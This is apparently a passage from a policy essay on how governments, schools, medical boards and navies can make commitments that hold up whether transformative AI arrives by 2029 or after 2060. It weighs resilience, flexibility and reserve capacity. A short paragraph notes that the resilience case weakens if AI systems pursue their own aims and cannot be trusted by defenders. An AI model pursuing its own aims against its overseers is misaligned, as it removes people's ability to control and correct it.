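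Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Officials who introduce strict safety rules now are assuming that advanced AI is coming soon, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it isn't. They can still adopt such policies, but they should state the assumption and arrange to revisit it.

A common argument holds that everyone should plan for AI to arrive early, because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Evaluators and trained staff, for example, would still be useful if AI came in 2050. On this view, there is no need to sort commitments by timeline. Taken far enough, though, the argument would justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case, that premature rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that never happened.

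Another difficulty in these cases is that "preparing" can mean very different things. A hospital could prepare for early AI by hiring two people to test radiology software, or by no longer training radiologists. If AI comes late, the first option will have cost two salaries for work that was probably useful anyway, but the second will have contributed to a shortage of radiologists that takes a decade to fix. The argument for over-preparing therefore supports only measures that do little harm if AI comes late.

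### When to act, and on what evidence

Sarma and colleagues also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it:

- Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, skills and computing should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, because programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart.
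- Economic adjustment, including education, can respond to measured effects such as job losses and falling wages.

The advice on economic adjustment is the easiest to test against the cases. Suppose the effects became unmistakable in official statistics at the start of 2032, and every institution immediately began work at its previous pace.

| Response | Earlier pace | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for one company's AI | 17 months | Mid-2033 |
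| A new school curriculum | 4 years 2 months | September 2036; the first pupils to have it throughout leave in 2049 |
| A redesigned bar exam | 8½ years | July 2040 |
| A change in medical school entry | 9 years | 2041 |

Waiting for the statistics would work for a regulator like Utah's, but it would work for the others only if the disruption took many years.

Sarma and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that their approach assumes gradual disruption and that governments have to build the means of responding in advance. Money for unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses and benefits that move with a worker from job to job all take years of legislation and administration. A government can therefore build a retraining scheme now, without choosing a date, and expand it when job losses appear. Waiting for job losses doesn't work for schools, because by then pupils would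 already have spent years on the old curriculum.

Economic statistics can also mislead. Radiologists' pay and vacancies rose for a decade after Hinton's warning, so a health service that followed the evidence would have trained more radiologists. That would have been right for the 2020s, but today's vacancies are very weak evidence of demand in the mid-2030s, when someone who starts medical school now will qualify.

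Tying security measures to demonstrated AI capabilities works better for software than for ships. A government can restrict a dangerous AI system within weeks of a bad test result, but a navy would need well over a decade to replace submarines that had become easy to find. For purchases that take this long, the more useful part of the advice is to assume a short timeline and pay for hedges before the capability has been demonstrated.

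Steady support holds up best against the cases, and it should be used for more than innovation. Medical teaching departments and the research teams that keep a licensing exam up to date are also slow to build and expensive to restart. Institutions should support both at some minimum level regardless of the latest forecast, and let forecasts affect only the amount above that minimum.

### Eight commitments and four arrival dates

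The next table shows how each commitment would turn out if an institution made it in 2027 and transformative AI then arrived shortly before 2029, 2035 or 2045, or not before 2060. "Good" means the institution would clearly be glad of its choice, "fair" means the choice would be of limited use or roughly worth its cost, and "poor" means the institution would regret it. Ratings marked with an asterisk are based partly on evidence from the cases, and the others are judgements.

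| Commitment | By 2029 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Not before 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad education | Fair | Fair | Good | Good* |
| In-house AI expertise | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Replaceable parts | Fair | Good | Good | Good* |
| Shorter review cycles | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Delegated power to amend rules | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Live training capacity | Fair | Fair | Good | Good* |
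| Fixed-technology purchases | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair* |
| Closing a profession's intake | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor* |

All the asterisks are in the last column because all the evidence comes from before AI transformed the world. It shows how commitments perform in ordinary times, and it is thin even for that. The rating for broad education rests on evidence about people who left school decades ago, and the one for replaceable parts rests mainly on the Navy's sonar. Purpose-built sonar computers also fell behind for reasons unrelated to AI, so fixed technology gets only "fair" on the longest timeline.

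Closing an intake is a bet that transformative AI will arrive early and be deployed quickly. If American radiology programmes took nobody in the 2027 Match, patients would notice no difference until 2032, when those trainees would have qualified. If AI had taken over the specialty by 2029, the closure would have spared several classes years of wasted training. If AI took over just before 2035, hospitals would first have gone about three years without new radiologists. Both ratings for closing an intake also assume that transformative AI would replace radiologists, which payment rules and insurers might prevent for some time.

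The case for in-house expertise and delegated power comes mainly from two legal researchers, Winter and Bullock (2026). In *Radical Optionality*, they advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably miss its best chance to respond proportionately. Detailed laws written in advance can also fail. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

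A regulator with delegated power can amend technical rules without waiting for a new statute, which helps on any timeline, but it might use the power badly. Bullock (2026) admits that to libertarians this looks like giving the government a power and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. Legislators can limit that risk by restricting the power to named subjects, requiring notice and setting an expiry date.

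Winter and Bullock are less convincing on money. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open, because even a 5% chance of helping with so large a change would be worth the expense. That reasoning would justify nearly any AI programme. A school system or licensing board has a fixed budget, so each new AI specialist leaves less money for other things. A few people who can test products and question suppliers may be very valuable, but the fiftieth specialist will probably add much less than the fifth.

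Shorter review cycles rate no higher than "fair" at either end of the table. There might be time for only one extra review by 2029, and if AI came after 2060, many reviews would find little to change. Reviewing more often doesn't guarantee learning, either. Winter and Bullock note that for over a decade the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off, while it kept growing at about 25% a year. A review is more likely to change something if reviewers have to compare their last prediction with what happened and explain the difference.

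Six of the eight commitments have no "poor" rating on any date, so they count as robust. Adding up the ratings to rank them would be a mistake, just as counting futures was in the fleet example.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor arrive at a similar list, though they start from a firm view of the future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world only as slow organisations adopted them. They then ask what governments should do if that view is wrong.

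Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two views would often fail, because defences against one danger can worsen another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Releasing AI models openly would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also refuse to use probabilities to settle the matter, since neither past cases nor a precise model can support the numbers.

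They recommend *resilience*, which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It means acting before anything goes wrong in order to limit the damage when something does. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets;
- building capacity, through technical expertise in government, AI literacy and transparency rules;
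- direct safeguards, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of harm and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open models and a variety of competing regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call everything outside the last group "no regret" policies. The label exaggerates a little, because the money could have gone elsewhere, but the regret should be small. The measures in the last group depend on a view of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Some American states are already experimenting with their own rules for lawyers and for AI prescribing. Other states can learn from the results, though a company that one regulator turns away can look for a more lenient one.

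The best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the internet survived its early worms, programs that spread from one machine to another and did billions of dollars of damage. Software makers paid people to report flaws, automated their testing and got better at issuing fixes, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI, which supports tying security measures to AI capability.

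### What the critics dispute

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most eager users will set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious institutions do. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Most of the doctors' use happened without any formal decision by a hospital. A medical board that counts only approved products will therefore underestimate how much AI already influences treatment. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a plan still makes the decision and signs the prescription, so these figures don't show that AI can get around a licensing law.

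The critics also doubt that spreading AI widely makes a society better able to respond to shocks. They ask whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good objection to open models, but it doesn't apply to in-house expertise or reports of harm. The AI Futures Project itself supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. Two groups with very different timelines agree on these measures, which is a good reason to think the measures don't depend on a particular timeline, though it isn't evidence that they will work.

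This debate is less useful to military planners. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for resilience doesn't help a navy decide how many submarines to buy. Their case would also be much weaker if AI systems became capable enough to pursue their own aims. The AI Futures Project points out that if neither the attackers' nor the defenders' systems could be trusted, there would be no defence.

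Narayanan (2026) has since made the condition explicit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he holds that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate is directly relevant to whether that condition still holds. In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents, and took this as a sign that AI can't yet do open-ended AI research.

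They also warn against treating existing institutions as fixed. Clinical trials, for instance, will slow any new medicine that AI discovers, but that should prompt people to ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. Likewise, even if slow institutions do hold AI back, bar examiners can't conclude that taking ten years to redesign the exam is satisfactory.

### What could be ready by 2029

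Much of the preparation would come too late on the shortest timelines. Sarma and colleagues concede this and add that most of their own research agenda wouldn't matter in that case. They conclude that institutions should start immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly.

The cases show that institutions can do quite a lot in two years. Washington's Supreme Court changed its rules for one group of candidates within days. Estonia planned to put AI tools in schools in about seven months, and Utah signed an agreement 17 months after setting up a new office. The objection is correct about curricula and submarines, but institutions don't choose them only for their value in 2029.

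Slow commitments have a different weakness because the world they were designed for may disappear. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead the field and AI may rest on different core technologies. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Ord therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to be wary of plans tailored to the details of today's world. A hospital that trained its staff to evaluate any diagnostic software would keep more of the benefit than one that signed a ten-year contract with the current market leader.

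### Whether robust advice is too bland

Sensible people argue for the opposite of several of these commitments, although a list headed by expertise, flexibility and good education can look like advice that nobody would reject. Hinton told hospitals to stop training radiologists. Many ministers and employers want earlier vocational specialisation, and people who distrust regulators prefer detailed statutes to delegated powers.

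Other items are empty until someone adds a quantity and a deadline. The Pentagon's commitment to "build technical expertise" meant very little when its Responsible AI office had filled only three of ten posts. A licensing board could promise to have four people able to test AI products by the end of 2027, and name the work it would drop to pay for them. Officials could then debate whether four was the right number, and outsiders could check whether the board had hired them.

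### What flexibility costs

Flexibility usually costs extra at the start, so it isn't worth buying everywhere. Suppose that making a computer system replaceable costs an extra 10 units, and that replacing it later would then cost 30 units instead of 80. The extra spending pays for itself if the chance of needing a replacement is above 10/50, or 20%. If that chance is 2% a year, the chance of needing a replacement within *T* years is:

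1 − 0.98^*T*

This passes 20% after about 11 years and reaches 57% over the 42-year life of a submarine. On these invented figures, replaceable parts are worth buying for the submarine but not for equipment that the Navy will scrap after five years. The calculation leaves out interest, which would delay the break-even point. It also counts only one replacement, although the Navy updates its sonar hardware about every four years.

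Flexibility can also weaken an institution's promises, including those to students preparing for an exam. Nurses and teachers may avoid a post that their employer could cut after next year's forecast, and a shipyard has less reason to train welders if it doubts the next order will come. An institution can't remove the conflict between flexibility and reliability, but it can say in advance which terms are fixed.

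An exam board might guarantee current students the subjects they enrolled in while keeping the right to change individual tasks at a year's notice. A navy that wants the right to cancel a boat can agree a cancellation fee with the shipyard, so that the navy, which benefits from that right, pays for it instead of the welders.

Changes that restrict people's freedom need more justification than others. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't impose such restrictions because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecast that AI will replace a profession by 2035 is such a belief, so it would be hard to defend closing the profession to newcomers because of it, even if the expected savings were large. Publishing the forecast and letting applicants decide wouldn't restrict anyone.

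### Keeping reserves that nobody is using

Spare capacity is easy to cut when budgets are tight. Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, observes that governments gutted many public health investments in 2025, leaving countries less ready for a pandemic. These cuts came only a few years after Covid-19, so even a recent disaster doesn't protect spare capacity for long.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why such cuts are predictable. Preparation benefits everyone, but whoever maintains the standby capacity bears the cost. Monitoring systems need continuous funding and skilled staff. Without them, the systems decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning, which makes them look even less worth funding. Managers also resist fixed triggers because they want to keep their discretion, and every false alarm makes the next warning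 less credible.

Mengesha proposes a public register for AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies. Each would file a plan stating what it would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that action and which resources it had set aside. It could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Nobody has tried such a bond for AI, and it would suit a private company better than a ministry, which would only forfeit public money. A ministry could still file a plan and rehearse it, and auditors could report when the resources in the plan no longer existed.

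A simpler way to protect the reserve is to use it in ordinary years. AI specialists can vet the software an institution is buying now, and a training programme kept open as insurance still produces doctors every year. Backup equipment is harder to justify because it mostly sits idle, but crews can use it in regular exercises, which would also show whether it still works.
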